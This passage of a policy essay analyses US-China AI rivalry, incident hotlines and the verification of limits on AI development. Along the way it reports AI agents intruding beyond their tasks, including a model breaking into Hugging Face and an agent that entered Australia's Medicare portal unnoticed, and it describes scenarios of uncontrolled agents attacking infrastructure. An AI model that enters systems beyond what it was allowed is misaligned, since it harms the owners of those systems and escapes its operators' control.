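Speed and uncertainty could plausibly have caused the calls for a slowdown. Executives who can see their own unreleased models know better than outsiders how quickly AI is improving, but they cannot be sure what a competitor is about to do. Self-interest could also explain the calls, because a company that is ahead would keep its lead if everyone slowed down equally.

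Fear of a public backlash may be another motive, since an executive who expects one would want to be on record as having asked for caution. According to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), relaying a report by the news site Axios, senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been rehearsing how the public and Washington might turn on them after an AI disaster. They think the most likely disaster is a large cyberattack, such as one that disables banking or the internet.

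The calls did not visibly slow model releases. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models in November, though they may have slowed research that outsiders cannot see. The US government did not take up the idea either. Rendall and colleagues cite the Trump administration among the critics of AI regulation who warn of losing ground to competitors. That argument depends on what China is doing.

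### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping gave a speech that presented China as the leader of a new global order for AI. CSIS interpreted it as a declaration that China intended to dominate the United States in the AI race. This interpretation concerns AI in general, not superintelligence.

Rendall and colleagues doubt the common American view that the United States and China are already racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they do not think China is obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that this account of China is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They compare the lobbying, much of which comes from the technology industry,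 with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. *Against racing to AGI* also doubts that a race to AGI has started.

Part of the disagreement is about what the race is for. China clearly wants a strong AI industry and a large say in international rules, and Xi's speech is evidence of this. But a country could achieve both by spreading good, cheap models through its economy and selling them abroad, without trying to be the first to build superintelligence. So the speech gives little reason to doubt CNAS's assessment that China is not focused on AGI the way Silicon Valley is.

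Chinese companies' conduct also fits commercial competition better than a secret race. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 for anyone to download, including its American competitors. A government would probably not allow that for long if it expected its best models to bring world domination. China's shortage of computing power is weaker evidence, because American export controls and limited chip production would cause a shortage even if China's leaders wanted to race.

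However, the case against a Chinese race relies mostly on public behaviour, which a government with a secret programme would try to keep looking normal. Secrecy can still leave traces. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed that they were working on a bomb. If China's best AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing and its companies stopped releasing model weights, that would be much stronger evidence of a race than a speech.

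China may also be holding back because its experts disagree with Americans about the technology. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical that language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence just by getting larger. If they are wrong, the United States may pull ahead while China works on other designs. A policy based on that scepticism could change quickly after an impressive American result. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could also push China into one. On balance, the evidence suggests that China is competing hard in AI but has not committed itself to reaching superintelligence first.

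An essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, suggests that views in Beijing may be shifting. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (Qiushi, 2026), published in November, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language about such risks to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

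The speed of recent progress is a more likely explanation for the Qiushi essay than ordinary strategy. A country that is behind does benefit if fear of disaster slows the country ahead, but Qiushi is written mainly for Chinese officials, so it would be an odd place for a message meant only to influence Americans. Still, an essay in a party journal does not commit the government to anything.

An American official could take hope from the essay, because a government that fears losing control of AI has a reason to limit its own projects. But the official might also worry, because the essay is a sign that some people in Beijing now take an intelligence explosion seriously. If Chinese leaders used to dismiss the possibility as science fiction, they had little reason to attack an American project to prevent it.

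## Can direct communication stop an AI incident from being misread as an attack?

In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players who blamed China for an attack on Los Angeles wanted to treat it as an act of war. A week later they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. A call from Beijing in that first week might have helped, but only if Chinese officials had known what was happening and the Americans had believed them. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. They have not yet explained how it would meet either condition.

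### What a hotline does and doesn't do

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, that makes a rival's conduct easier to interpret. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, distinguishes such measures from arms control. The new channel between the United States and China would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and it has no means of enforcement or verification. Governments that want to slow development, shift the balance of power, or enforce and verify commitments need inspections and agreed limits.

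A hotline therefore does nothing about the commitment problem. An honest call about today's accident won't remove a leader's fear of what a rival will do with AGI in two years. The call addresses the narrower danger that a government retaliates for an attack nobody ordered. Such a mistake could do great harm, because a runaway agent might get into networks that also serve nuclear command systems. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review suggests the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks, possibly including cyberattacks.

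### The Cold War channels

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. When he decided to withdraw the missiles, he announced it on Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of mistranslation.

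The hotline proved useful during the Six-Day War of 1967. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Soviet commanders could have mistaken the flights for an American intervention against Egypt. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, what the aircraft were doing, and Kosygin passed the explanation on to Egypt.

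Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting. In 1979 President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, and Carter publicly called this inaccurate. Leaders can send threats and lies over a hotline as quickly as honest explanations, and the recipient has to tell them apart.

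The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine problem. American and Soviet warships had often harassed each other in the 1960s, and some had collided. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, avoid simulating attacks on each other's ships, and announce their manoeuvres with agreed signals. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints.

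American officials reported far fewer serious incidents after the agreement. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, about 150 American and Soviet vessels crowded into the Mediterranean without a serious collision, although the Soviets did practise attacks on American carriers. Better relations in the early 1970s probably explain part of the improvement, but the annual meetings continued even when relations were terrible in the early 1980s. The agreement could not stop deliberate acts, such as when Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988 because the Soviet Union objected to their sailing through waters it claimed.

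In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital. Al-Sayed describes the centres as a secure link, staffed around the clock, for notifications under arms control agreements. Most of the messages are routine, standardised notices about events such as missile launches. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the link to cyber incidents, which makes it the closest precedent for an AI channel. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the American election. The Russian government denied interfering, so the link let the two governments discuss the incident but did not settle who was responsible.

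It is hard to say how much these channels reduced the risk of war, since the superpowers had also avoided war before 1963. The evidence is strongest for the naval agreement, because officers could compare the number of incidents before and after it. But the agreement also addressed an easier problem, because a captain knows where his own ship is and can usually see the other one, whereas an AI company may not know that its agent has broken into anything.

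### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Brookings Institution's *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, five years of unofficial talks between the Washington think tank and Tsinghua University in Beijing had laid the groundwork.

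The statement required little of either side, because neither had announced any plan to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. It also gave neither side a way to check the other's systems. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute considers the statement an important point of agreement, but says both countries show signs of integrating AI more deeply into their nuclear systems (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*).

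The Trump administration returned to the subject in 2026. In May, around the time of a summit in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead, and that he wanted to spread American practices and values to the world. Chinese officials who read this might have wondered whether the talks were meant to reduce risk or to lock in an American lead.

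On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls. Leaving them out probably made agreement easier, but they are the American policy that most directly affects China's AI companies.

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week and agreed to the channel and to a continuing dialogue on AI. The two governments' announcements are nearly identical, but they use different names for the subject. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says the next exchange will take place "by November 2026". *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, refers to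 AI and says the next round will be in November. China's Foreign Ministry also announced a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in charge. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list those topics.

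The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. Beijing's account was vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate more about AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The article does not mention military decisions, the dialogue or the incident channel. Beijing may well accept Bessent's version, but it has not publicly committed to it.

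Bessent's own wording also varied. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first refers to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". Under the narrower version, an army could let AI run a small cyber operation alone, and small cyber operations are the ones a rival is most likely to misread. It is also unclear what "involved" means, since the word covers both a human who approves a list of targets once a week and one who approves every strike. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has proposed that the two countries define "meaningful human control" together, so that they can't use the same words for different levels of autonomy. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding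 would work.

China's Commerce Ministry said on 24 September that China and the US had held their first AI dialogue during that month's trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). It is unclear whether the November round took place. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date for it, and neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview mentions a session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

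### One incident, step by step

Suppose an American company is testing a new agent, and the agent gets onto the internet and into the computers that run a regional power grid in China. No one at the company has noticed. Engineers at the grid see someone entering commands that could cut off the electricity.

The engineers would probably not know who was responsible. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face did not know where the attack had come from until OpenAI told them, according to Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*. The American models they first used to investigate refused to analyse the attacker's commands, because the safeguards did not distinguish an investigation from an attack. They switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

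**Reporting to Washington.** The company has to discover the intrusion and tell its government before anyone can warn China. OpenAI took about two months to notice that its agent had entered Australia's Medicare portal. Al-Sayed thinks the nuclear model fits AI worst when it comes to telling the government. The 1987 centres report what governments do with their own weapons, but private companies build the most advanced AI, and the US government regulates them lightly. Several recent intrusions are known only because the companies reported them. Al-Sayed concludes that a channel is pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies.

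This is slightly overstated, because China could use the channel to ask about the intrusion. If Beijing gave the time and place, American officials would know what to look for, and a company that searched its records for those details might find the agent within hours. But China would have to reveal what its defenders had seen, which it might not want to do if it suspected a real attack.

Washington and Beijing have not said which incidents a government must report. If every unauthorised intrusion counts, officials would have to send many trivial warnings, each revealing something to the rival about what unreleased American models can do. If only serious damage counts, China would hear nothing until the damage had been done. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one side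 could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. He cites the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as a good example, so his main criticism is that the new channel is unfinished.

Neither government has said who would staff the channel. The US Treasury negotiated it, but the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility for AI and national security. China's Foreign Ministry handles AI through its arms control department, but the first dialogue took place in trade talks that the Commerce Ministry reported. A warning about an intrusion into the power grid might therefore go from one economic official to another while the two militaries watched the intrusion and interpreted it on their own.

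This kind of failure has happened before. In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. It had told Russia in advance, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on before the crews saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

Baptista and Chen report that an American message could describe the operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The governments have not said what China should do next. China could acknowledge the message, delay any retaliation for an agreed period and send technical details to help the company stop the agent. Jiang, who has proposed a dedicated military hotline, warns that automated systems might escalate the exchange before people had time to take these steps, much like the "flash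 war" that Brundage fears.

### Why should anyone believe the warning?

A government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident, so a warning should calm the recipient only if it is more likely to follow an accident than an attack. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 40% chance that the intrusion is deliberate. The table shows how their estimate should change if Washington calls it an accident before they have to act, and if they hear nothing.

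| Chance of a message after a real accident | Chance of the same message after an attack | Estimated chance of an attack after a message | Estimated chance of an attack after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 18% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| 20% | 30% | 50% | 37% |
| 90% | 5% | 4% | 86% |

In the first row, the channel works well, but it also makes silence more alarming. If China expected a prompt warning after any accident and a company was slow to notice one, China could become almost certain that it was under attack. In the second row, American officials would nearly always claim an accident, so China would learn nothing from the claim.

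The third row describes a country whose companies rarely notice their accidents in time, which is a realistic possibility after the Medicare intrusion. An attacker can prepare an explanation in advance, so it is more likely to send one in time than a government responding to a real accident. A message therefore raises China's estimate of the probability of an attack from 40% to 50%. Faster detection by companies would make their government's warnings more believable, which is a better argument for regulating companies than Al-Sayed's general point about accountability.

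In the last row, the message comes with evidence that an attacker would want to keep secret. Washington could list every system the agent had entered, including those the Chinese had not yet found. A real attacker would lose its access by sharing that list, so sharing it is a costly signal, an act that is believable because someone with bad intentions would lose too much by doing it. An honest sender would lose something too, since the list would show how the American model had got in.

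A denial is harder to support with evidence than an admission. Nonzero describes a hypothetical case in which someone outside government uses a hacking agent to take down part of the American power grid. If Washington suspected China, Chinese officials would have no logs to hand over, because they would know nothing about the attack.

Even a message that China only half believed could be useful. In the cyber games described earlier, players responded more slowly when they were less sure that a government was behind an attack. A note from Washington saying it was still investigating might delay China's response by a few hours, which could be enough for the company to find its agent.

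### China's unanswered calls

The United States and China already have a military hotline, agreed to in 2008. Fortune (2023) describes it as a multistep process in which one capital asks the other for a call or video conference and the other has 48 hours or more to respond. The two sides can talk sooner if they want to. Kristen Gunness of RAND recalled that when American officials called during an incident in March 2009, "It just rang". Chinese officials also refused calls in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States.

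Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University thinks the problem is that, in the Chinese system, junior officers can't take the initiative with Americans and nobody wants to talk until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. A faster line would not fix this. In the power grid example, China's leaders could spend those days deciding whether to retaliate while Washington's message went unanswered.

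But some calls have got through. According to a book by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, discussed in Responsible Statecraft's *Were the US and China really on the brink of war* (2021), General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, twice called his Chinese counterpart to calm fears of an American attack, in October 2020 and shortly after the Capitol riot of January 2021. Milley was offering reassurance, whereas in 2023 the Americans wanted China to account for its own balloon. Chinese officials may therefore be more willing to hear about a runaway American model than to admit to a runaway Chinese one. If so, American calls could go unanswered, as in 2023, if the runaway model is Chinese and the Americans most need an explanation.

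*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues for a dedicated channel because the existing lines lack adequate speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. An officer who answers a general military hotline may not understand a report about stolen model weights. Technical experts on a separate line would be more likely to understand it, and experts on both sides might be able to discuss a software fault without waiting for a political decision. However, they could not promise on their own authority that their government would refrain from attacking.

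Supporters of the channel mostly make modest claims for it. Lonergan thinks such measures could reduce tension and the risk of accidental escalation, and notes that both governments worry about AI's role in nuclear decisions even as they compete. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hold back even these. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the California nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, emphasizes regular contact before anything goes wrong.

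The Cold War record supports that emphasis. Naval officers met every year under the 1972 agreement, and operators on the Washington-Moscow hotline exchanged test messages every hour, often passages from literature. If Washington and Beijing sent a test alert every week, they would at least learn who answers, how long a reply takes and whether the message reaches the people watching the networks, though the tests would not prove that either side was honest.

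## Can verified limits on AI development remove the reason to rush or strike?

Unlike a hotline, an agreed limit on AI development could ease a leader's fear of what a rival will build next year. If both sides stop or slow down together, the balance of power changes less, so there is less for an attack to prevent.

Rivals have little reason to believe each other's promises to stop unless they can check them. The checks also have to uncover a secret programme early enough to act, because governments can do little once it has succeeded.

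### Catching a cheat in time

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. If the follower secretly kept developing AI, it would need 12 months to catch up, because it makes much of its progress by copying the leader and has less to copy as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later has more chips and needs less time to catch up.

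Suppose inspectors need four months to find a secret programme, and the leader then needs three more to restart its own. The table compares this seven-month delay with the catch-up times in Gan's model.

| When the cheating starts | Months the cheat needs to catch up | Months to detect and respond | Months to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12.0 | 7 | 5.0 |
| After one year | 8.6 | 7 | 1.6 |
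| After two years | 5.7 | 7 | None (1.3 too late) |

The agreement stops working after about a year and a half, although neither country has visibly gained on the other.

Inspections can deter cheating even if they miss some of it. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating successfully is worth 3.2, and the race that follows if inspectors catch the cheat in time is worth 1. Once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32%, cheating is worth less on average than keeping the agreement.

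A leader considering a strike may want better odds than that. If the leader believes there is a 40% chance that the rival is cheating, and inspectors who would catch 32% of cheats find nothing, the estimate falls only to 31%. In the earlier bargaining example, attacking became worthwhile at 25%, and inspectors would have to catch half of all cheats to bring the estimate down that far. The leader could reasonably start from a lower estimate if cheating is likely to leave the rival worse off, but only if the rival's leaders agree that it is.

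As the time available shrinks, inspectors have to look harder, and eventually the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth. With Gan's baseline costs, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost extends the agreement to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months, so near-equals have the least time to respond. China is a few months behind the United States in models but much further behind in chips, so the two countries are more like Gan's main case than like near-equals.

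Gan's numbers are illustrative, and in the model the paused leader loses if the follower overtakes it at all. With the same numbers, a leader that waited out a full three-year pause while its rival cheated would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The deadline therefore matters only if the rival's temporary lead is itself dangerous, for instance because the rival could use it to attack.

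### What inspectors could check

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, because nobody can build the most advanced AI without it. Three technical surveys cover most of the methods: *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The table combines their findings.

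| Method | What it can show | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Where new chips go and who owns them | Older chips that nobody tracked, and what any chip is doing | Feasible now for new chips, harder for old ones |
| Data centre inspection | Whether declared chips are present and stay there | Undeclared sites | Could start at once, if governments allow it |
| Power monitoring | Large hidden sites, and whether declared work fits the power used | Small sites and disguised work | Usable now for large sites; sensors for checking work need research |
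| Mechanisms in or on chips | Where a chip is and what it has run | Chips without them, and skilled tampering | Basic features exist; secure versions need years of work |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of breach | Small, loyal teams | Could start with little preparation |

Chip accounting works best for chips that haven't been made yet, because few factories can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million existing advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

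American export controls have tested chip accounting in practice, and many chips got through. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's computing power and eight times the capacity of the Horinger data centre. A treaty might do better because China would have agreed to help count chips, whereas it has no reason to help enforce American export controls.

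Inspectors can do a lot with simple tools. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none are removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though it is labour-intensive and not continuous.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. The owner could keep a log, and inspectors could re-run a sample of the logged work to see whether the results match. Both sides would need to trust the computers used for this, which would first have to be built. Another option is to limit how much data can flow between groups of chips, so that they can still be used to answer customers' questions but can't efficiently train a large model together. This would not require inspectors to see any code, and Scher and Thiergart think it would take only minor changes to existing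 technology.

Power use can reveal a large hidden site. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. But a hundred H100s fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning and draw about as much power as a mid-sized business. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the owner is trying to hide them.

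A chip could also report on itself. How quickly it answers signals from servers in known places can prove roughly where it is, but anyone who extracted its secret key could fake the answer. Baker and colleagues think features built into chips could eventually give the clearest view of what the chips do, but warn that one side may not trust the other side's suppliers. External devices that intercept data passing between chips avoid part of this problem, because both governments could examine the devices and attach them to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart thought developers could design and test one kind of secure add-on in under two years. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* gives a first outline of a design, and its designer wants critics to look for flaws on paper before anyone tests it in a laboratory.

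Whistleblowers can expose a secret AI project without any new technology. If 200 people know about the project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people it is 18%. In practice these chances are not independent, since a government would choose loyal people and threaten their families if it had to. But a large AI project also needs electricians, cooling technicians and suppliers, and it is hard to ensure that all of them are loyal.

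Baker and colleagues recommend combining verification methods so that each covers the others' weak points. Six independent methods that each had a 30% chance of catching a breach would catch 88% of breaches. But a state planning to cheat would look for a way around all six at once, so the true figure would be lower.

### What an inspection gives away

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors had to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one, the SS-25, that looked much like it from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so inspectors could distinguish them by measuring the neutrons coming through the missile's container. They did not need to open the container or learn how the warheads worked. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable physical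 measurement would reveal a dangerous AI system before it did harm.

Vaynman and Volpe, in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, say that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. AI is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors who look closely enough to tell its military uses from its civilian ones also learn secrets. Inspectors who examined an AI model's code, training data and uses could learn how an army plans its operations and where it is weak, whereas a visit to a nuclear reactor reveals little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

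Inspections can also reveal targets. An accurate list of a country's data centres, with the number of chips in each, is what a rival would need to plan an attack. Some proposals would make this worse by moving all AI chips into a few monitored sites. Koopmanschap and Barten like this idea because someone could then cut the power to a whole site from one point, but a missile could also cut the power by hitting that point.

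The dead zone is a much bigger obstacle to limits on how countries use AI than to limits on how much computing power they use. An inspector can count chips without reading any code, just as the neutron detector worked through a closed container. Vaynman and Volpe's objection gets stronger again if inspectors have to know which model the chips are training. The devices that Baker and colleagues describe are meant to let inspectors check this without exposing the model, but no version exists that either government could rely on.

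Vaynman and Volpe propose making military uses of AI easier to recognise instead of trying to cap AI. A small group of leading states and companies, which they call an "AI cartel", would agree that military systems must carry a digital watermark, use distinct hardware or run on separate networks. Members would audit one another and refuse to supply military AI to countries that didn't follow the rules. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to large markets.

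Vaynman and Volpe take some encouragement from the history of rockets. In the 1960s the superpowers based their nuclear missiles and space launchers in similar ways. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into underground silos to protect them, while the space launchers stayed above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. This change came from separate decisions by military planners and civilian space authorities, but Vaynman and Volpe think governments could make such a change on purpose.

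The cartel would help the analysts who disagreed about a satellite photograph of a rival's data centre, but only if military sites carried the marks, and a state with a secret programme would leave them off. The proposal also does little about the advantage of reaching AGI first. Vaynman and Volpe assume that the great powers will reach major milestones at nearly the same time, so no one will have long to exploit a lead. Leaders who shared that assumption would already have little reason to strike.

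### Slowing down, stopping or building together

Other proposals do try to change what a country gains by moving first. *Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, describes a scenario in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, companies publish all their AI research, and dozens of them catch up with the leaders. In 2035, development pauses for five years, with AI at about the level of top human experts.

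Publishing the research makes coming second much less frightening. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where coming first was worth 100, countries stopped racing once coming second was worth at least 60. Publication also doesn't depend on the winner's generosity, as a treaty promising the loser a share would, because rivals already have the research. The slowdown also replaces a sudden shift in power with a series of small ones, which governments can more easily settle by negotiation, judging by the bargaining models.

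The obvious difficulty is that the leading country gives up its lead. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that monitoring can show whether a rival has broken a rule but doesn't give either government a reason to keep accepting the deal as leaders and relative power change. Each side would also have to trust the initial declarations, the inspectors and the monitoring equipment. The objection is fair, but it applies to every arms control treaty, and some have lasted for decades because both sides kept finding them useful.

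*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery for halting dangerous AI work everywhere. Governments could build it before they agreed on whether to use it. Barnett and Scher favour then using it for a halt that might last decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if companies built it soon. They rate the risk of war as low under a halt and high under either a national race for AI or a standoff based on sabotage, but these ratings are the judgement of committed supporters of a halt.

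While every country observes a halt, nobody can win the race, so there is no prize for rushing and nothing for a strike to prevent. But a halt also makes successful cheating more valuable. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country that accelerated while its rival held back raised its chance of being first from 50% to 75%, which was worth 20. If the rival had stopped completely, a country that cheated successfully would be certain to come first, and the gain would double to 40. A halt therefore needs better inspections than a slowdown in which development continues.

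A joint project would give one international body the sole right to build the most advanced AI and let its members share the results. Members would have nothing to gain by racing each other, because they would all be working on the same project. But they would have to agree on who controlled it, and one of them could copy the project's work and leave. They would also need to know that no member was running its own project at home, so the inspections would be much the same as for a halt.

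The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto over punishments. Each side asked the other to trust it during the transition, and the plan failed. A joint AI project would face the same argument over whether the leader hands over its models before or after the follower opens its laboratories.

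The slowdown is very ambitious, but for a leader who fears sudden attack or defeat, it looks the most robust of the three, because a single undetected breach would matter least.

### When dangerous AI gets cheaper

All these agreements get harder to enforce as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100s today and better methods cut that number by two-thirds each year. After two years it would take about 11,000, close to the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. After four years it would take about 1,200, in a site that looks like a hospital or hotel from above. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones hold up better, because inspectors follow each chip individually.

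Governments could respond by lowering the limit. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. This threshold is about 1/600 of the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect, so the treaty would depend almost entirely on tracking chips from the factory and on whistleblowers.

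A treaty could also restrict research into better AI methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that AI would keep improving through better data and algorithms if a treaty limited only computing power, and considers how inspectors could check compliance with a research ban. Checking is easier while few people can advance the field and they need many chips to test their ideas. Once AI systems can do the research, inspectors may have no human experts to interview.

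*Plan A* instead proposes publishing research. Publication reassures rivals and makes a secret breakthrough less likely, but it also gives a hidden project everything the open ones have learned. A halt with a research ban would deprive the hidden project of those ideas, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to know what anyone is working on.

Open-weight models cause a similar problem. No treaty can recall the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded, so anyone who cheated could start from the best public model instead of from scratch. They would still need chips to improve it, which is why the draft treaty sets a separate, lower limit for further training of existing models. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which knowledge spreads from leader to follower lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15. An agreement that let companies keep publishing the weights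 of their best models would lose that extra time. Banning publication would burden China more than the United States, because Chinese companies rely on open releases while the strongest American models are closed.

### Does a pause favour whoever cheats?

Supporters of *Plan A* answer the fear of secret projects with a good argument that such projects would be slow. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. If the other 1.5% all went to one secret project, it would have about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million chips, far more than Horinger. In Gan's model, quadrupling research computing power doubles the speed of research. On that assumption, the secret project would move at about 12% of the speed of an open project that used all the other chips, and would need about eight years to match one year of the open project's progress.

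This is much more reassuring during a slowdown than during a halt, because even a slow programme gains on rivals that have stopped. The reassurance also depends on the 98.5% estimate. The project's own researchers had different intuitions about secret programmes, and *Additional research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty". Limiting the production of new chips would help in either case, because in Gan's model growth in computing power shortens the time to respond.

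For inspections to deter cheating, the other country must also be willing to respond. Gan assumes that it would restart its own programme, but that threat is weak if racing is extremely dangerous. When Gan uses the risks of a scenario in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused than race. A follower that knew this could cheat without fear of a response, however good the inspectors were. The threat becomes credible after about six months of the pause, once safety research has made a race less deadly. Gan also finds that if both countries commit to the same amount of safety research and can verify it, the agreement in the main example lasts for more than 25 months instead of 19.

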